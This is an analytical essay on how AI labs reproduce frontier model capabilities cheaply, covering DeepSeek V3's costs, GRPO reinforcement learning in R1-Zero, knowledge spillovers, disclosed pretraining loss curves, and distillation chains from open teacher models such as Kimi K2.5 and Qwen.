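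DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. Eight bits cover such a narrow range that one extreme value can spoil the precision of the rest, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and added up the results at higher precision. It tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions.

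DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip designed to comply with American export controls. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Because V3's experts are spread over many machines, the chips needed about as much time to communicate as to calculate. DeepSeek wrote software that lets the chips do both at once.

None of these techniques requires another model's answers. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert wrote that only three to five other labs had done many of these optimisations well. But leading labs can use the techniques too, so they explain V3's low cost better than they explain how DeepSeek caught up. Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, and they expected those labs to copy DeepSeek's published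 improvements almost immediately. Lambert also thinks Chinese labs are probably only slightly more efficient than American ones.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU hours to pretrain V3, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million.

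The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million hours. It concludes that DeepSeek's training followed the usual relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on a rental price, which is a poor guide to what a company spends when it buys its own chips. Patel and colleagues were confident in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They say developing the compressed attention method alone took a team several months.

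The figure also appears to omit the training of an in-house teacher. During post-training, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with outputs from a model in its own R1 series. The 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include training that teacher, since DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, took 101,000 hours to train.

The fair comparison for V3's cost is the final training run of an American model. Patel and colleagues say Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 came out six months later and, by that figure, was several times cheaper to train.

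The NSA, CISA and FBI object that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies cite DeepSeek's own report and offer no independent accounting.

If "true cost" means what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omission is tiny. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o in late 2024 was $10 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens would have cost $10,000. If it means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to get equally good data without American models, the omission could be far larger, but nobody has calculated it. In either case, DeepSeek's chips still spent 2.664 million hours on pretraining.

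### How R1-Zero learned to reason

The suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI centred on reasoning, and R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence against it. DeepSeek trained V3's base model, which had only been pretrained, with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. *Confucius3-Math* (Wu, Cai et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning alone can produce advanced reasoning in a language model.

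The training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. DeepSeek researchers published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics question, and writes a group of separate attempts, 16 in R1-Zero's case. A program gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. R1-Zero could also earn a reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

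Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable. It also limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. The updated model then tries new problems. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

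Earlier methods often trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would turn out. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the group's average, which saves the memory and compute that the second model would need.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January 2025 preprint, or to 77.9%, according to the peer-reviewed version published in Nature that September. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer as training went on, and it began to check and revise its own work without being given examples of how to do so.

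R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, and then did more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. R1-Zero had come close to that score without any examples, so they were not the main source of R1's mathematical ability.

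According to the Nature version, training R1-Zero cost $202,000, again at $2 per GPU hour, and the total for R1 was $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. However, DeepSeek already knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length could work.

### Why a model must make its own attempts

The way GRPO works explains Lambert's point that a student must learn from its own attempts. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of choices the model has just made. Another model's attempts would contain few of the student's own mistakes, so GRPO could not use them to correct those mistakes. They would also contain many choices the student would almost never make. The student can still learn from another model's attempts through supervised fine-tuning.

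To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had to generate about 5.3 million attempts at problems on its own chips. Its published settings were 32 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and 10,400 steps.

A model can learn from attempts it made slightly earlier in training. When training Confucius3-Math, a model for school mathematics, Wu and colleagues generated up to three to nine times more attempts than each batch needed, because the method rejects problems on which all the attempts are correct or all are wrong. Some usable attempts were left over once a batch was full, and saving them for the next batch improved results by up to three percentage points for the same amount of raw data. The saved attempts came from the same model one step earlier, not from another company's model.

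Interconnects says the Chinese labs' open research shows that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, despite their shortage of chips. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and programming. Each specialist began with supervised fine-tuning on selected examples and then learned through GRPO. DeepSeek combined their skills through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. DeepSeek trained both the teachers and the student. It estimates that V4 is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

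Text from an American model could still have entered through the examples used for fine-tuning. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to solve mathematics problems without such examples, but those problems had answers that a program could check. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted skills such as using software tools and completing long programming tasks. These skills are often harder to reward automatically, and Lambert thinks Claude has become a much more valuable teacher for them than it was for earlier skills. Lambert also expects that advantage to fade within months as other models catch up, leaving followers with many teachers to choose from.

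Labs that can do their own reinforcement learning may still distill because of the weakness in China's data industry that CNAS described. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that a Chinese research team tried local suppliers and found the quality so unreliable that using them was a waste of time.

### Answers from other models on the open web

A follower can learn from a leader's model without querying it. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted huge numbers of its answers online, and anyone who collects web pages for pretraining will pick up some of them. R1-Zero had no teacher during reinforcement learning, but its base model may already have learned from another model's worked solutions.

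In the Nature version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* cited this denial when V4 came out. DeepSeek also told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

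These statements come from the accused company, and the reviewers could not check them against all its training data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature's news team that it was impossible to be completely sure. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Patel and colleagues, writing eight months before the Nature paper came out, believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, but did not say how much or at which stage.

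o1 is unlikely to have been an indirect source. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI previewed o1, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces. However, the web pages could have included step-by-step solutions by GPT-4 and similar models. Those may have mattered, because GRPO can only strengthen correct attempts that the model already makes. The base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began, and nobody knows how much of that ability came from text written by other models rather than people. Repeating the R1-Zero experiment with a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT could help show this.

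If absorbed text turns out to matter, followers depend on earlier frontier models in a way that leaders can't easily undo, because blocking accounts doesn't remove pages that are already public. But American developers also train on the web, so absorbed text gives followers no advantage over them. Absorbed text would help explain why matching an old capability gets cheaper for everyone.

### What the $26,000 model started from

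Confucius3-Math seems at first to be an even better example of cheap capability without a teacher. Wu and colleagues at NetEase Youdao, a Chinese education company, trained the 14-billion-parameter model entirely through reinforcement learning, mostly with variants of GRPO. They used about 540,000 problems and 13,109 GPU hours, which cost about $26,000 at the usual $2 an hour. The model beats the far larger R1 on most of their tests.

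However, they started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. They tried four candidates and chose DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It responded best to a short trial of reinforcement learning and was already strong in mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Test | Starting model | Confucius3-Math | DeepSeek-R1 |
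| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese school mathematics (company's own test) | 82.9 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 93.9 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.7 | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model a lot, especially on AIME 2025, and took it past R1 in places, which imitating R1's answers alone might not have done. But the starting model could already solve more than two-thirds of the AIME 2024 problems because DeepSeek had paid to train R1 and distill it. Wu and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a cheaper alternative to distillation, arguing that a powerful teacher is expensive to query or run, but they avoided that expense by starting from the distilled model DeepSeek had given away. They also note that the R1 paper found distillation more effective than reinforcement learning for a small model.

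The company also used another model during training. A program could check answers to the publicly available problems, but many of the company's own problems had several parts or needed written explanations, so a language model judged those attempts.

The $26,000 therefore paid for the last stage of a much longer process. DeepSeek had already spent about $5.9 million on the reported training runs for V3 and R1, and Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen model. Both companies are followers themselves, and they let anyone download these models for free.

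## The case that what spreads is knowledge rather than outputs

NetEase Youdao's $26,000 run also relied on discoveries that other people had paid for, including that GRPO works and that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason. The third view of cheap replication is that followers depend on leaders mainly for discoveries like these, even if they never query a leader's model. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so a follower that could skip the research would save a great deal.

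### Published methods, proof and know-how

Published methods are the easiest kind of knowledge to trace. Almost every large language model is a transformer, an attention-based design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as a guide to dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. A model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as the budget grows, so a developer can estimate the result of a large run from several small ones.

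OpenAI's version put too much of the training compute into model size. In 2022, Google's DeepMind published a correction that anyone can read for free. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, is that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

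Proof that something is possible can help a developer even when the method stays secret, because it can then commit people and chips to a problem it knows is solvable. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, since other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one had done it.

Papers leave out know-how, such as which promising ideas failed and which settings make a large training run unstable. Researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper later co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest rival. Job moves have probably helped Chinese labs trying to catch up less, because the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there, according to Epoch AI. It guesses that pay is part of the reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much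 as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

### How other developers reproduced o1

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and more thinking time. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but did not disclose the training problems, the algorithm, the reward or the amount of compute.

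Other developers had to work out whether the model needed feedback on every step of its reasoning or only on the final answer, and whether it should search through many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek tried feedback on every step and search, both of which its R1 paper lists as unsuccessful attempts, and found that rewarding final answers was enough for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek and Alibaba released early reasoning models in November 2024, within 11 weeks of o1's preview, and DeepSeek released the full R1 in January. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch also notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were longer.

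Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. For o1, Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects the two base models, and is weak evidence of how much compute it took to train each one to reason.

These dates fit the idea that o1 set off the others' work, but they also fit the idea that its influence was smaller. Before o1 appeared, DeepSeek already had GRPO and was using it to improve a model's mathematics. DeepSeek may have gained from OpenAI the confidence to push the method much further, and it might have done so anyway, perhaps a few months later. We also can't tell from o1 whether knowledge alone was enough, because some followers may also have trained on OpenAI's outputs.

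### How academics came close to AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a clearer case because its imitators had no teacher model. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. DeepMind did not release the program or a large collection of its predictions until July 2021.

According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew only an outline of the method. They knew that AlphaFold 2 compared a protein's amino-acid sequence with those of related proteins and used attention to find patterns in them. They also knew that DeepMind had trained the whole system together, from sequence to finished shape, and that the part that built the shape accounted for how molecules rotate in space. The detailed architecture, training techniques and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) were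 secret.

A team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed its own versions of the missing parts. It published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI read the two systems' scores from a published chart, on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. DeepMind's outline was enough to build a good system, but the details it had not yet published probably accounted for much of the ten-point gap.

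The compute comparison is less certain. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. Its figure implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, but the V100's specialised matrix units can run about four times faster. If the team used those units at the same fraction of their top speed, RoseTTAFold took nearly twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

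Either figure was within reach of an academic laboratory. AlphaFold 2 took roughly a thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek used for V3, and the protein structures needed for training were in a public database. A university that learned the outline of a frontier language model could not train one as easily.

### What OpenAI's record of pretraining loss gives away

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed how good its models had become at one basic task, without disclosing how it had improved them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns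 a probability to each possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to "chocolate", the larger the penalty. The loss is the average penalty over a whole test text:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%.

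OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The values below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

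| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The older entries would have given a competitor in 2024 a good idea of where to put its effort. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) argues that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 also support Epoch AI's assumption that the two share a base model.

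The 2026 entries show that pretraining can still improve quickly, although OpenAI's test text was small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. The entries contain nothing about data or architecture. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that, a rival can't tell whether OpenAI ran larger training runs or found better methods. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

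Within days, outsiders began combining the record with other clues. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research, and cited the common belief that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those years. gw suggested that the sudden fall in loss could therefore come from applying a backlog of ordinary improvements while rapidly enlarging the training runs, but offered this only as a default explanation until a better one is found. Even if this is right, a follower still has to find the improvements.

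On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and accepted that revealing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov cautioned that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

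At the price per FLOP that DeepSeek reported for V3's pretraining, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, and although part of that goes to serving customers, the final training run of a typical Claude model is evidently a small expense for the company. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need huge amounts of it. A follower that learned the results of those experiments could avoid much of the leader's cost.

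Anthropic evidently thinks such results would help its rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Why knowledge may not close a tenfold gap in compute

Epoch AI doubts that spillovers are strong enough to let followers compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To make up for that, the followers would have to benefit far more from new knowledge than Anthropic does, and Epoch AI sees little reason to expect this. Leading labs read the followers' papers and can copy their open models. They also hire from poorer labs and universities, so know-how moves in both directions.

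Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day a leader released it might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Research on other industries also suggests fairly modest benefits from other firms' research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2–3%. Epoch AI says this isn't directly comparable with savings in compute, but the estimate hardly suggests a tenfold advantage.

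The most direct evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which shows that leaders' discoveries have not freed them from doing research. But nobody knows how much they would have spent without those discoveries. A follower that needs three experiments for each success instead of ten would still spend heavily. The companies probably also spend some of the money on developing their own ideas, which they would not need if they only wanted to match an old model.

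The objection that knowledge flows both ways is also weaker when the goal is to reproduce an older capability cheaply. If Chinese and American labs copy each other's improvements, the gap between them may stay the same, but both can reach GPT-4's level for less money than before.

### Methods that pay off mainly at large scale

Some methods save a large developer far more than a small one, even if both know about them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had calculated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

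Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Including estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brought the total to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

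They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the budget. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for an old method and C⁻ᵇ for a new one, where C is training compute. The factor by which the new method saves compute then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b were 0.8, the saving would grow about fourfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. If a and b were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale.

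By this method, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the budgets common in 2017, and by a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. At the larger budget, Chinchilla's rule cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to about 3,360-fold, but the transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together may give only about a 20-fold reduction, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over ten years.

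The large figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in either exponent would change them a lot. Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in scaling exponents and found that such changes contributed very little to progress. They inferred this from the published results of many models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly. Budgets grew over the same years that algorithms improved, so it is hard to distinguish steady progress from methods that work better at scale using published results. The direct comparison is more convincing on the transformer, if the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested.

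*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that model, a follower without enough compute would gain nothing from a leaked method.

The followers that matter here train at scales well above those where these methods lose their value. A chip running at the speed DeepSeek achieved for V3 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about half a minute. Gemma 2 9B used over 30 times as much compute as the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, and V3 used about 250 times as much. Companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore get most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale, while university groups and hobbyists get much less.

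Even small developers gain something from public knowledge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) combined openly published model designs and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about eight hours on one chip at V3's speed, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly twofold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year for overall progress, though Patel and Han tested only pretraining and used fairly easy benchmarks.

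### Which ideas needed a frontier-scale run

A leader can be first without being indispensable, because someone else might have made the same discovery soon afterwards for less money. Google trained the larger of its original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was already large at that scale, so other researchers would probably have noticed it.

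Smaller groups have also produced methods that frontier developers use. In 2021, Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company, introduced rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of tokens. Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, which makes attention run faster on existing chips. DeepSeek contributed GRPO and its compressed attention cache. None of these methods has changed the field as much as the transformer did.

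Epoch AI observes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It grants that these advances may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that well-funded labs developed them. But these labs also employ many of the best researchers, so they might have led even with smaller budgets.

Chinchilla's rule is more likely to have needed a leading lab to discover it. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters, to establish it. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake in OpenAI's earlier rule partly to its small test models, and partly to how OpenAI counted parameters and began its training runs. The later researchers could use much smaller models than DeepMind's because they knew what result to look for.

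Training a reasoning model required a base model that could already solve some problems, and OpenAI had one well before its followers did. But by December 2024 DeepSeek had V3, and a company with that model and GRPO could plausibly have discovered long reasoning without o1's example. If so, OpenAI's lead only saved followers some months and some failed experiments.

Ideas that look useless in small tests are the hardest to find without a leader. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help little at small scale or even make a small model worse. A university group that tried such a method would reasonably drop it. Nobody knows how often this has happened. Only a developer willing to pay for a large test can learn that the method works, so even a rumour of success could keep a follower from abandoning it.

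## The case that a teacher is needed but need not be the current leader's model

The fourth view of cheap replication is that examples from a stronger model matter a great deal, but many models can supply them. A follower that knows a method works still needs something to train on. Once one developer releases a capable open-weight model, anyone can download it and train on its outputs indefinitely. Cheap models would then depend on past frontier spending, which produced the first teachers, but not on continued access to the leaders' newest models.

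### Why an older teacher may be enough

To match the frontier of 12 months ago, a follower needs a teacher at about that level, not today's. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so one has usually been available at the required level for five to eight months. The follower would therefore still have a teacher if OpenAI and Anthropic closed every suspicious account.

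An open model is in some ways a better teacher than a closed one. Leading companies hide their models' reasoning traces, but anyone who runs an open model can read everything it writes. They can also use probability distillation, which Interconnects says is impossible with closed models that outsiders can only query.

The drawback of using an open model as the teacher is that someone has to run it. Nathan Lambert says his team at the Allen Institute for AI used millions of GPU hours on a US government supercomputer, and donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3. A Chinese lab that is short of chips may therefore prefer to query Claude even when an open model would be an equally good teacher. It could instead pay a cloud company to run the open model. According to CNAS, the big American cloud companies also host models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

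### From Kimi K2.5 to Inkling

In the clearest recent example, a Chinese model helped train an American one. Moonshot released the Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. On 15 July, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This step took a small fraction of the compute, while most went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at problems.

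Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab extended the chain with a model about a quarter of Inkling's size, described in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). An early version learned partly through on-policy distillation from Inkling, and the company then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows the company's figures, in per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparison.

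| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions, no tools) | 29.4 | 29.7 | 31.6 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 76.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recalling facts) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 20.6 | 68.3 |

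Each student matched or passed its teacher on the first three tests, though none came near Fable 5. On factual recall, Inkling-Small scored less than half as high as Inkling. Inkling-Small also had better pretraining data than Inkling, so not all of its gains came from the teacher and the extra reinforcement learning.

Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. By that rough guide, Inkling in July 2026 matched the frontier of 11 months earlier, with help from a six-month-old open teacher. The company has not published a version trained without the teachers' data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the teachers contributed.

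Inkling had a teacher but still took a lot of compute to train. It has 41 billion active parameters, and by the usual formula its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5. The teacher probably saved Thinking Machines time and the work of collecting good examples. The company also borrowed from DeepSeek-V3, whose mixture-of-experts design Inkling largely follows.

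By November, Thinking Machines Lab had caught up with Kimi K3, a much newer Moonshot model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the company's second-generation model beats Kimi K3 on three of six coding and research tests and loses on the other three. The company credits improvements at every stage of training, including more efficient pretraining and one large run of reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that a teacher matters most at the start, though a developer can also change teachers between generations.

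### What happened when Olmo 3's developers swapped teachers

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in November 2025, is the best-documented student because its developers published all its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning traces for chat and safety. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model from March 2025, generated most of those for mathematics and programming. A third open model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B from April, graded open-ended answers during reinforcement learning. These teachers were between seven and ten months old when Olmo 3 came out.

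Ettinger and colleagues sometimes had to replace a teacher for legal reasons. Other researchers had used Meta's Llama models to rewrite mathematics web pages, and the results made excellent training text, but Llama's licence restricted their use. Ettinger's team therefore repeated the rewriting with Qwen3. They tested each dataset by mixing it with ordinary web text, training a partly finished model on the mixture and measuring the gain. They also recreated a Llama-written programming dataset under a permissive licence.

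| Dataset and test | Gain from original, written with Llama | Gain from replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First mathematics set, MATH | 16.0 points | 18.5 points |
| First mathematics set, GSM8K (school problems) | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| Second mathematics set, MATH | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Second mathematics set, GSM8K | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Programming set, HumanEval | 10.3 | 5.0 |

In mathematics, the new teacher was clearly about as good as the old one, although the amounts of text differed somewhat between the trials. In programming, the new teacher produced only half the old one's gain from the same amount of text, but the gain rose to 13.5 points with two and a half times as much. A developer that loses one teacher may therefore be able to compensate by using more text from another.

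These trials are the most direct evidence that teachers are replaceable, but they cover an easy case, because rewriting a page that already contains the mathematics takes less skill than solving a new problem. Qwen3 was also a recent model when the team used it, so the trials don't show what happens when the replacement is older or weaker.

Ettinger and colleagues also found a way for a model to keep learning from a teacher after imitating it stopped helping. After the first round of fine-tuning, further training on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse. The team then paired each Qwen3 32B answer with a poorer one from a tiny Qwen3 model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better one. Its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 66.2% to 70.7%. After a long run of reinforcement learning, an updated version reached 78.1%, against 70.9% for Qwen3 32B, though Qwen3 32B remained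 ahead in programming.

Olmo 3 also relied on leading models, however. Before post-training began, the team used reasoning traces written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a small trial, one such dataset raised scores by about 14 points in mathematics and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. To teach the chat version of Olmo 3 to search the web, the team recorded GPT-5 doing so, at most three months after GPT-5's release. The team used a leading model for this newer skill, whereas it could choose among open teachers for a familiar one like mathematics.

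### How one teacher's answers reach many students

DeepSeek started another set of chains in January 2025, when it used R1's answers to train several small models based on Qwen and Llama. NetEase Youdao built its $26,000 mathematics model on one of them, and many other groups have trained these models further. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests a program that compares a model's writing with that of possible teachers. The program identified R1 as the teacher of every such descendant in the test, even after other groups had retrained them.

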